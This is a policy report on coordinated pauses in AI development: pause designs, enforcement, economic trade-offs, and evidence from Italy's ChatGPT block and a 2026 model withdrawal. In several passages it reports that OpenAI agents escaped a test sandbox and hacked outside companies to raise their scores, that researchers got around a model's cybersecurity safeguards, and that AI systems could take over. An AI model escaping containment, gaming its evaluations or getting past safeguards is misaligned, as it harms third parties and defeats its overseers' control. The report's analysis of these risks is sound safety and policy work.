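# The effects of a coordinated pause on AI development on prosperity and safety

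## What a coordinated pause is and where matters stand

A coordinated pause on AI development is an agreement among several AI developers or states to stop specified AI work for a time. Supporters hope to use the time for safety research and for writing laws. Opponents argue that a pause would delay cures and economic growth, and that rivals might carry on regardless. A general pause covers all frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), whatever their use, while an application-specific pause covers only one use of AI or one line of research. As of early December 2026, nobody has tried a coordinated pause on frontier models, so most numbers about its effects come from economic models, scenarios and expert judgement rather than measurement.

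### How developers make and run a frontier model

Developers begin by pretraining a large language model. They feed a neural network a vast body of text and other data, gradually adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that data well. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), this is the slowest and most expensive stage, and the one in which the model gains its basic capabilities. Developers then fine-tune the model with shorter rounds of training on selected examples or on ratings of its answers, which change how it behaves and can sharpen particular skills. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

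All three kinds of work need compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, and they largely compete for the same chips. A developer that stops training can use its training chips to serve customers' requests. Stopping training does not by itself take any existing product off the market.

A pause on pretraining also does not freeze what existing models can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that companies were also raising capabilities at inference, by having a model reason at length before it answers. Caputo took this as a sign that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which now looks premature because Anthropic, the developer of Claude, plans to begin pretraining its next flagship model in January 2027. Still, an agreement that named only pretraining would leave fine-tuning and longer reasoning unrestricted.

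### Who stops, what stops, when, and until when

Anyone drafting a pause has to decide who stops, what they stop doing, what triggers the pause and what ends it. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* recalls the open letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The start and end of the pause did not depend on any particular event or result.

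Later that year the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published a more worked-out design. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, laid out five steps:

1. The developer, or an outside body, evaluates each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, and stops work on similar models.
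3. The other developers hear of the failure and stop their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause the developer seals the model off, guards it against theft, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers take up the work again only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

In Alaga and Schuett's design, every frontier developer would ideally take part. Besides stopping training, developers would hold back releases, restrict customers' access to similar models already on sale, and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett were less certain about stopping the research itself. A developer cannot restrict access to a model once it has published the weights for anyone to download, so they wanted participants not to publish the weights of frontier models at all. Because this kind of pause can affect products that people already use, its economic cost could begin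 on the first day, which is not true of a pause on training alone.

The scheme differs most from the open letter in its trigger. A pause begins whenever a model fails its tests. Alaga and Schuett wanted the threshold for failing to be very high, because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that a dangerous model wouldn't trigger one. They did not say where that threshold should lie or which models count as "similar", so two groups could sign the same text and disagree about when to pause and which models to include.

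Enforcement is just as loosely defined. The mildest of the four versions in the paper relies on goodwill and public pressure. In the others, developers agree among themselves to pause under set conditions, all submit to a single auditor, or are bound by law. Agreements among competitors to hold back products raise antitrust problems, which Alaga and Schuett flagged and which remain unresolved. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might still prevent the labs from pausing together. Sending the notices through a third party could reduce some of the difficulty.

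In a survey of 51 experts that the GovAI paper cites, 93% thought labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But testing has changed since this early proposal. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett knew of no standing evaluation for the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. By July 2026 OpenAI was running one, and its agents escaped the locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The five steps assume that testing is safe, but testing now needs precautions of its own.

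### Pausing, pacing and stopping alone

A slowdown, which the AI companies now call pacing, reduces the speed of progress without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to align each model (make it reliably do what its makers intend) and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build it safely.

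The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks pacing misses the point. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 is little help if the driver has no idea where the edge is. I think the disagreement depends on whether evaluators can recognise a dangerous model before anyone builds or releases it. If they can, a slower approach gives people time to react. If they can't, the case for stopping outright is much stronger.

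A pause by one company is different because everyone else carries on. Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them may be safer if all slow down, but any lab that slows alone risks losing its customers and its lead. Anthropic argues, in Fudan University's summary, that a lab that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving the wider safety aim. Its pause might even do harm if the developers who caught up were less careful.

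### Wealth first or superintelligence first

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. One hope for a pause is that it would let the benefits of weaker AI spread before superintelligence exists. In this "wealth-first" scenario, AI makes most people much richer, and superintelligence comes later, if at all. In the opposite scenario, superintelligence arrives while most households have gained little, and broad prosperity follows later or not at all. "Wealth-first" is only a descriptive label, and economists and AI researchers have no established term for this scenario.

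The overall effect of a pause is not obvious. It delays superintelligence, but it may also delay the models that would have made people rich. Much depends on diffusion, the spread of existing AI into firms, public services and households, because diffusion can continue while frontier training is paused.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

The current round of calls for a coordinated pause began at Anthropic. In June, co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, described in *When AI builds itself* how far AI was already speeding up AI development. By Anthropic's own count, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Clark and Favaro warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. They wanted leading developers and governments to have a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier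 work together (Quartz, 2026). One condition was that labs be able to verify that rivals abroad had stopped, so that nobody could "jump ahead in secret" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that 1,386 of them have signed. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories say the world lacks those tools today, which is a problem for anyone who wants an immediate pause. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that a bad implementation could make things worse.

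Amodei published his first essay on September 12, and within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it helped build its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents would do. His plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek terms with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step, but the second needs government support and the third needs China's cooperation.

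Meanwhile, the companies had begun to stop some work on their own. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause model training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had also paused part of its training. That month, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that this came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

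The best-documented case is Anthropic's delay of its next flagship model. On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. According to UA.News, smaller research runs continue in the meantime, and the company may extend the delay if its security work falls short. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

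*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. It concedes that there probably was some delay, since the company disclosed one of "more than a month" in its stock-market prospectus in October, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also notes that new Claude models still went on sale in September and November. Those releases make the sacrifice look small, but they also show that a company can hold up training while its customers go on getting improved models, at least for a few weeks.

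Both companies now want rules that bind everyone. Amodei proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and some form of pacing. According to Tech Trenches, the speed limit would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. It would set those thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

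The White House has shown no interest in slowing down. In September, President Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI, had already argued against mandatory testing because American models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese models would not. Fortune (2026), which quotes Sacks, counters that many regulated industries stay competitive. In November, Trump opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 3 December, he signed a law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, which the administration expects to lead to more data centres, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting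 for energy projects*.

Congress's position may be less settled. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause on advanced AI. But it is unclear what shape AI legislation will take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Chinese officials called the September appeals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reported. They had some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that deny it advanced chips. If China's government sees the plan as a way to keep the country behind, it has little reason to sign.

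In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The list does not include slowing AI development. Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in November that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement recorded the agreement.

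The closest thing to an agreement on pausing is the Paris Call for AI safety, which governments, scientific organisations and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have backed. Its text mentions restricting, pausing or stopping models. But as Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* explains, it has no sanctions or deadlines and names no international authority with the power to order a stop. The provision also seems better suited to switching off a system that misbehaves than to halting frontier training.

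### Full speed as the baseline

This report measures the effects of a pause against full speed, the path AI development would take without one. That path has its own risks. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as July's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's judgement, and nobody has measured or modelled the risk. But anyone who counts a treatment arriving a year late as a harm of pausing also has to count any disaster averted that year as a benefit, and ask whether full speed would have delivered the treatment at all.

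## How the scope of a pause decides what it blocks

Two pauses of the same length can block very different benefits, depending on what they forbid. A halt to all frontier training delays every use that would gain from a stronger general model, while a pause on software used for hiring doesn't affect cancer research. Two proposals from autumn 2026 fall in between. One would gradually replace the world's AI chips with chips that can't train new frontier models. The other would forbid only research that makes AI better at improving AI.

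A pause can also apply at different stages of a model's development and use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes limits on training, on post-training (the fine-tuning that follows pretraining) and on inference. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, limits on training come too late, and a government has to control how people run it.

### A halt to all frontier training

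The broadest pause bars companies from training or improving frontier models, including models they use only internally. It is the simplest of four options in *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group suggests that a government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their compute for inference.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares two versions of the halt that differ in how companies use their compute. Let *x*, *s* and *i* be the shares of compute that go to capability research, safety research and inference. Both versions set *x* = 0. An all-inference pause also sets *s* = 0 and *i* = 1, so all the compute goes to serving customers. A "pause with safety" leaves *i* unchanged and moves the freed compute to safety research, so that *s* = *s*₀ + *x*₀, where *s*₀ and *x*₀ are the shares before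 the pause.

Two pauses with the same ban on training could affect businesses that rely on AI very differently, depending on where the freed compute goes. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on serving customers. If the company used the 64% to serve customers, they would have more than four times as much compute as before, which could make service cheaper and faster. If it moved the 64% to safety research instead, customers would get no extra compute.

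The all-inference pause is also easier to verify. Inspectors only need to confirm that nobody is using compute to train or improve models. If the pause allows safety research, they must also confirm that the work really is safety research. This is difficult because making a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too.

Ideally, monitoring equipment would distinguish training from inference without revealing too much about a data centre's work. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what happens if states don't trust that equipment. They could demand to see every workload or, as a last resort, switch off the chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off. This would also end inference, so distrust between governments could deprive people of the chatbots and coding tools that the halt wasn't supposed to affect.

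If monitoring works, people keep the products they already have, and businesses can keep finding new uses for them. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) thinks today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. This is a judgement, and nobody has measured how much of future models' benefit today's models could deliver.

Users would lose the next generation of general models and the improvements those models would have brought. Specialised models might still be allowed, because *The Closing Window* would permit some training runs, such as those with small compute budgets or in narrow, safe fields. A company could still train a model to predict how proteins fold if it stayed under the compute limit or obtained approval. The size of that limit therefore matters much more to drug discovery and robotics than to someone who uses a chatbot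 to write letters.

Existing models would also keep improving in practice, and not only through longer reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists other ways to get frontier-level performance from a smaller model by using more compute at inference. A user can sample many answers and keep the best, combine several models, or give the model tools and let it work through a task in steps. Both a drug company and a criminal looking for flaws in a bank's software can use all of these methods during a halt.

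### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" of about 10 years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead.

The plan relies on a difference between inference and training. During inference, data passes through the network in one direction and the weights stay fixed. During training, the chip must also work backwards through the network to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and then change the weights. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the researchers, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs. He adds that neither a person nor a model could use such chips to train the model's successor. Manufacturers could also make the chips run only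 models that have passed a safety standard.

Some existing chips can run an AI model but can't train a new one. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, describes products from vendors such as Taalas that store a model's weights in read-only memory, so nobody can change them. This also greatly reduces the power the chips need. In an opinion article about the proposal, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say that rapid turnover among frontier models limits the appeal of these chips today. A chip that holds last year's model soon loses its value, but it would stay useful for much longer if no new models were coming.

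Ordinary inference chips offer less assurance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that people could probably repurpose some of them, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. It rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible and estimates they would take one to four years. During that time, governments would have to find and register the existing training-capable chips and verify that nobody was training on them. The old chips would go out of service only after production of the new ones had picked up.

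The argument that a pause can be enforced depends on how much equipment training requires. William Fithian, a statistician and another co-author, estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A company that wanted to go well beyond Astra in secret would have to hide the purpose of a huge data centre for months. Purchases of this size also leave sales and tax records. The supply of new chips is easy to cut off, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it buys its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss.

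This advantage shrinks over time. According to *Beyond Training*, the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls roughly threefold each year on the most demanding benchmarks. If that rate continued, someone could match a model trained on 100,000 chips using about 3,700 chips after three years and about 400 after five, in the same training time. The rate would probably slow in a pause, since researchers discover efficient methods partly by training models. Even so, a few hundred chips are much easier to hide than a data centre the size of a park. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar objection to hardware limits in general, predicting that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available machines. Eichengreen and colleagues accept part of this objection and make the length of the pause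 depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

The hardwired pause has one advantage over a simple halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that when compute keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and ending production of training-capable chips would limit that growth.

Chatbots and coding agents would keep working, perhaps at lower cost. The losses would fall mostly on people who need to train or adjust models. A hospital using a chip with fixed weights couldn't adapt the model to its own scans, and a robot maker couldn't retrain its software after moving a camera. If users found a serious flaw in a model stored in read-only memory, the owner would have to filter its output or replace the chip. Over a decade, these small losses could add up to a large one, especially in robotics, where companies have to fit software to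 new machines.

In the English version of their article, published in Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues suggest protecting science through internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. A biologist who needed a new model would then depend on getting time at one. They also warn that developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. Beyond the political problem, high prices in a frozen market would delay the spread of AI to poorer users.

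None of this works if a major power opposes it. The researchers study only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has stopped.

### A ban limited to AI research

A narrower proposal, the research-only pause, is based on the view that only a small part of AI work is deeply dangerous. It would ban work to make models better at improving models and research into the main remaining obstacles to human-level general AI. It would also ban training environments that teach models broad strategic skills over long tasks, since an AI could use those skills to seize control. Companies could keep building systems for mathematics, biology, chemistry and ordinary software.

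Milder versions of a research-only pause have already been proposed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes limits on compute, or on using AI to automate AI research, as the most representative approach so far. One option from the AI Futures Project would keep the models used for AI research behind the newest ones, by nine months in its example. These measures restrict the tools that AI researchers may use, whereas a research-only pause would stop much of the research.

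Supporters of a pause on coding and automated AI research claim that it might speed up biology and materials science. Developers now put enormous amounts of money, data and labour into coding and AI research, and they would have to redirect those resources if that work became illegal. Without a pause, companies in the middle of recursive self-improvement might outbid everyone else for chips, leaving little for other sciences. Supporters concede that the gain wouldn't last, because models would improve more slowly and progress in other fields would eventually fall below what it would have been without a pause.

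There seems to be plenty of compute to free. In Larsen and Dean's example, cutting capability research from 64% of compute to 19% raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. But their "capabilities R&D" covers all work on better models, and a research-only pause would free only the compute used for the forbidden kinds. Without a subsidy or a rule, the freed chips would go to whoever paid most, which might be an advertising firm rather than biologists.

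Staff are less interchangeable than chips. An engineer who builds training tasks for coding could build them for chemistry too, but chemistry answers are harder to check. A computer can test a program in seconds, while a claim about a new material may have to be tested in a laboratory. Some engineers would surely move into science if companies paid them to, but nobody has measured how many would or how useful they would be.

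The claim also assumes that specialising makes a model much more capable in its field. Supporters guess that using a frontier model's entire compute and data budget on biology would make it 10 to 100 times more capable there. They also expect that such a model would pose no danger through AI research. Both expectations hold only if skills transfer weakly between fields. If learning to write software and plan long projects also makes a model better at biology, a ban on training those skills would make it worse at biology. And if learning biology makes a model better at planning experiments in general, it may also become better at AI research, which would make the ban less safe.

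Recent evidence suggests that separating these skills will at least be difficult. In June 2026, Anthropic released a single model that was strong in several fields. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), its skill with software flaws made it useful to people who protect computer systems, and its grasp of biology and chemistry made it useful to companies that develop medicines. Criminals could have misused the same abilities. Anthropic may have trained the model on each field directly, so this doesn't prove that skills transfer between fields. A better test would train two models with equal compute, leave AI research tasks out of one, and compare how well both do in biology. Still, the June model shows that the most useful products combine abilities that a research-only pause would try to separate.

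Coding is the hardest case. A pharmaceutical company may use a coding agent to analyse its trial data, and an AI lab may use the same agent to improve its training software. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Regulators could allow coding except for AI research, but they would then have to monitor how people use the model as well as how its developer trained it.

Supporters admit that this makes the ban harder to enforce than a general halt. Inspectors would need to know which data and training environments went into every large run, and developers could argue that a disputed environment was meant for biology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers several such checks, including reviews of training methods and logs of training data. It also finds a problem with inference, because inspectors must make sure that nobody uses a model capable of restricted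 research for that purpose. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so they would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be confident. Unlike a research-only pause, the hardwired pause can ignore small clusters, at least at first.

The research-only pause might still have a practical advantage, because AI companies would have less to gain from breaking the rules if they could go on selling better tools for science and ordinary software. A general halt threatens their business, which gives them a strong reason to cheat or to lobby for an early end. Whether this advantage outweighs the greater difficulty of catching violations depends on how much profit remains in the permitted fields, which nobody knows.

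### A pause on one use

An application-specific pause restricts particular uses of AI but not its development. A government might, for example, stop employers from using software to rank job applicants, or stop hospitals from acting on an AI diagnosis unless a doctor has checked it. A regulator can also suspend a single product, as Italy's did with ChatGPT in 2023.

Regulators enforce a pause on particular uses of AI where people use the system. Labour inspectors can ask an employer how it chose its shortlist, and health authorities can check what a hospital has bought. They don't need to count chips or negotiate with China. But general models make enforcement harder, because a recruiter barred from buying hiring software can still paste CVs into a chatbot.

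The developer can help restrict a use by blocking certain requests, but such restrictions don't always separate good purposes from bad ones. In the public version of Anthropic's June model, Claude Fable 5, classifiers (programs that sort requests by topic) sent anything touching cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave the version with some safeguards lifted, Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. A chemist with an innocent question about a new medicine would therefore have got a worse answer from Fable 5, for the same reason as someone trying to make a poison.

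Restrictions can also affect uses or users they were not meant to cover, because a system that serves many purposes often can only be shut off for all of them at once. When Anthropic could not restrict access to the two models by nationality, it withdrew both from everyone.

An application-specific pause blocks the benefits of the use it forbids, so they are easy to identify. A pause on hiring tools takes up more of employers' time and may deny some applicants a fairer hearing, if the software was better than the people it replaced. A pause on AI in drug design could lead to deaths, so even a narrow pause can do serious harm.

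The table compares how the four scopes would affect five fields. The entries are judgements based on each proposal's terms and on the assumption that governments let people keep using existing models.

| Scope | Chatbots | Coding agents | Drug discovery | Robotics | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to all frontier training | Stay in use, with no stronger successors | Stay in use; better tools and longer reasoning still help | Existing models stay; small specialised ones may be allowed | Small models may continue; very large ones stop | Frontier training stops; safety work may continue |
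| Hardwired pause | Stay in use, perhaps at lower cost | Stay in use, perhaps at lower cost | New models depend on old chips or scientific preserves | Retraining for new machines becomes difficult | Large experiments move to preserves or stop |
| Research-only pause | Can improve, but more slowly in the long run | Ordinary coding continues; training for long strategic tasks may stop | Continues and might speed up at first | Continues, unless its training teaches forbidden skills | Work on self-improving AI stops |
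| Pause on hiring tools | May not rank applicants | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

### When the scope misses the harm

The last row shows why an application-specific pause does little about the dangers that worry the AI companies most. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while taking a test inside the company, without any request from a customer. Rules about hiring, medicine or any other commercial use would not have applied. The danger came from what the models could do and how they pursued a goal, and both existed before OpenAI sold anything.

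An AI could escape control while helping to build its successor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives misalignment and AI takeover as its main reasons for a halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible because he thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. On this view, the danger comes from the general model, whether the customer is a hospital or a bank, so a rule has to restrict how people build or run that model.

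Banning a single use of AI could help if that use would otherwise lead to disaster. For example, forbidding AI systems to control nuclear weapons removes one way for a faulty system to kill people. But a capable model with internet access has many other ways to do damage, and a government relying on such bans would have to think of them all in advance.

A general pause, by contrast, can be too broad for a harm and still fail to stop it. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects women who have taken time off to look after children. Halting the next frontier model wouldn't help them, because the program already exists and the employer can keep running it. The halt would also delay new models for chemists, teachers and everyone else. A government would do better to suspend the program until its maker fixes it.

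### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, presents a formal model of the case for treating uses differently. In it, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that is more productive and improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will cause a disaster, and the damage would differ between sectors. Some sectors might be unable to go back to the old technology after a disaster, so adopting the new one early can be a lasting mistake.

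Waiting has value in this model because people learn. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. A much simplified version, which leaves out time and the difficulty of going back, says that sector *i* should adopt the technology when

*g*ᵢ > *p* × *d*ᵢ

where *g*ᵢ is the gain from adopting, *p* the probability of a disaster and *d*ᵢ the damage it would do in that sector. Take two sectors that would each gain 10 units, and a 5% chance of disaster. If the possible damage is 100 units in one sector, the expected loss is 5 and it should adopt now. If the damage is 400 units in the other, the expected loss is 20 and it should wait until the probability falls below 2.5%.

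In the full model, society does best when firms adopt the technology gradually, typically speeding up as confidence grows. Unregulated firms adopt it too quickly if they don't bear all the damage they may cause. A single rule for every sector, such as a uniform tax on the technology, helps but generally can't produce the best result. In the example above, a tax high enough to prevent adoption in the dangerous sector would also prevent it in the safe one, since both expect the same gain.

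In the model, faster technical progress also makes it best to adopt the technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A mistake with a more powerful technology does more damage, so it is more worthwhile to find out first whether the technology is safe. This contradicts the common argument that people should hurry to adopt AI because it is improving fast.

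In the model, application-specific limits are better than a general pause for harms that arise in use. They would let low-risk sectors go ahead while high-risk ones waited. But damage in the model depends on which sectors adopt the technology, and July's attack took place before any sector had adopted the agents that carried it out. That kind of risk begins in the developer's own laboratory, where rules for hospitals or banks don't apply.

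People also learn more about a technology when it stays the same for longer. When AI development runs at full speed, a year of accident-free use in hospitals may be little evidence about a model released last week. During a halt to frontier training, hospitals and banks would gain experience with models that changed much less, and governments could allow riskier uses one at a time. The halt could therefore make it easier to judge which uses are safe, even though it doesn't distinguish between them.

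## What past bans and research pauses did

There has been no coordinated pause on frontier models to study. The nearest evidence comes from cases in which people suddenly lost an AI product, and from the United States pausing funding for two kinds of biological research. Losing a product is more abrupt than a halt to frontier training because it takes away something people already use. The research pauses are closer to what supporters of an AI pause want, but they covered far smaller fields.

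### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, citing privacy law. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses the next day and restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting users object to the use of their data for training.

The block was a good natural experiment because it came as a surprise and for reasons unrelated to how useful ChatGPT was at work. Economists could compare changes in Italians' work with changes over the same days in the work of similar people in countries where ChatGPT was still available. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups' work would have changed in the same way without the block.

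The best-known result, a drop in software releases after Italy banned ChatGPT, is also the least reliable. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about 50% over the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. But releases are rare, with an average chance of only 2.4% on a given day, and broader measures of coding didn't change significantly.

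Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced their earlier paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and looked at four working days on each side of the block. It found no significant change in overall output, but Italians closed fewer issues, the bug reports and requests that programmers work through. The chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4%.

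Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days without it, and project owners accepted a larger share of their code. ChatGPT may have been giving them faulty code that took a long time to fix, or it may have distracted them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners, finding that they gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, while experienced programmers gained more in learning and sharing knowledge. The study compared GitHub users in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all, from eight weeks before Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, changes to code and proposals to add code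 to a project. Programmers' use of new languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, code reviews, discussions and issue reports rose by 9.6%.

The studies' different lengths probably explain part of their disagreement. Four days is too short to see whether a project falls behind, but a longer study leaves more time for something else to change in only one country. The 6.4% loss is the more relevant estimate for a pause lasting months, but it is based on ChatGPT in early 2023, which did much less of a programmer's work than today's coding agents do.

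Both estimates also measure the effects of an incomplete block. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose suddenly, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They therefore think a complete block would have had larger effects. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether switching tools or evading the block had distorted their results and concluded that it made little difference.

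When Italy blocked ChatGPT, investors seem to have expected lasting damage to some companies. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, ranked companies by how many of their workers' tasks ChatGPT could do or improve. They compared Italian companies with companies elsewhere in Europe of similar size and profitability in the same industries. During the block, the shares of the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than those of the less exposed. Small and young companies suffered most.

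The 9% figure is a gap between two groups of companies, not a loss for Italy as a whole. The paper found no significant change in the total value of the Italian stock market, and it suggests that large companies may have gained a little because the block held back smaller rivals. The gap remained two months after ChatGPT returned, so investors may have been worrying about future regulation as well as the month-long block.

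The peer-reviewed version, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues' *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), concentrates on financial analysts, and its abstract doesn't include the 9% figure. Analysts in Italy published fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened. The comparison between analysts is convincing because any bad news about a company would affect both groups.

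### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, users around the world lost access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks. The US government imposed export controls on it and on Claude Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5's release on 9 June, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that the method let the model identify certain software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the controls applied to foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Everyone lost access because Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality.

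The seriousness of the problem is still disputed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround gave access to the full cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic denied this and said that several other companies' models could find the same flaws. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an extra filter that blocks the reported method and sends such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The underlying model hadn't changed, and nobody had been asked to stop training a new one.

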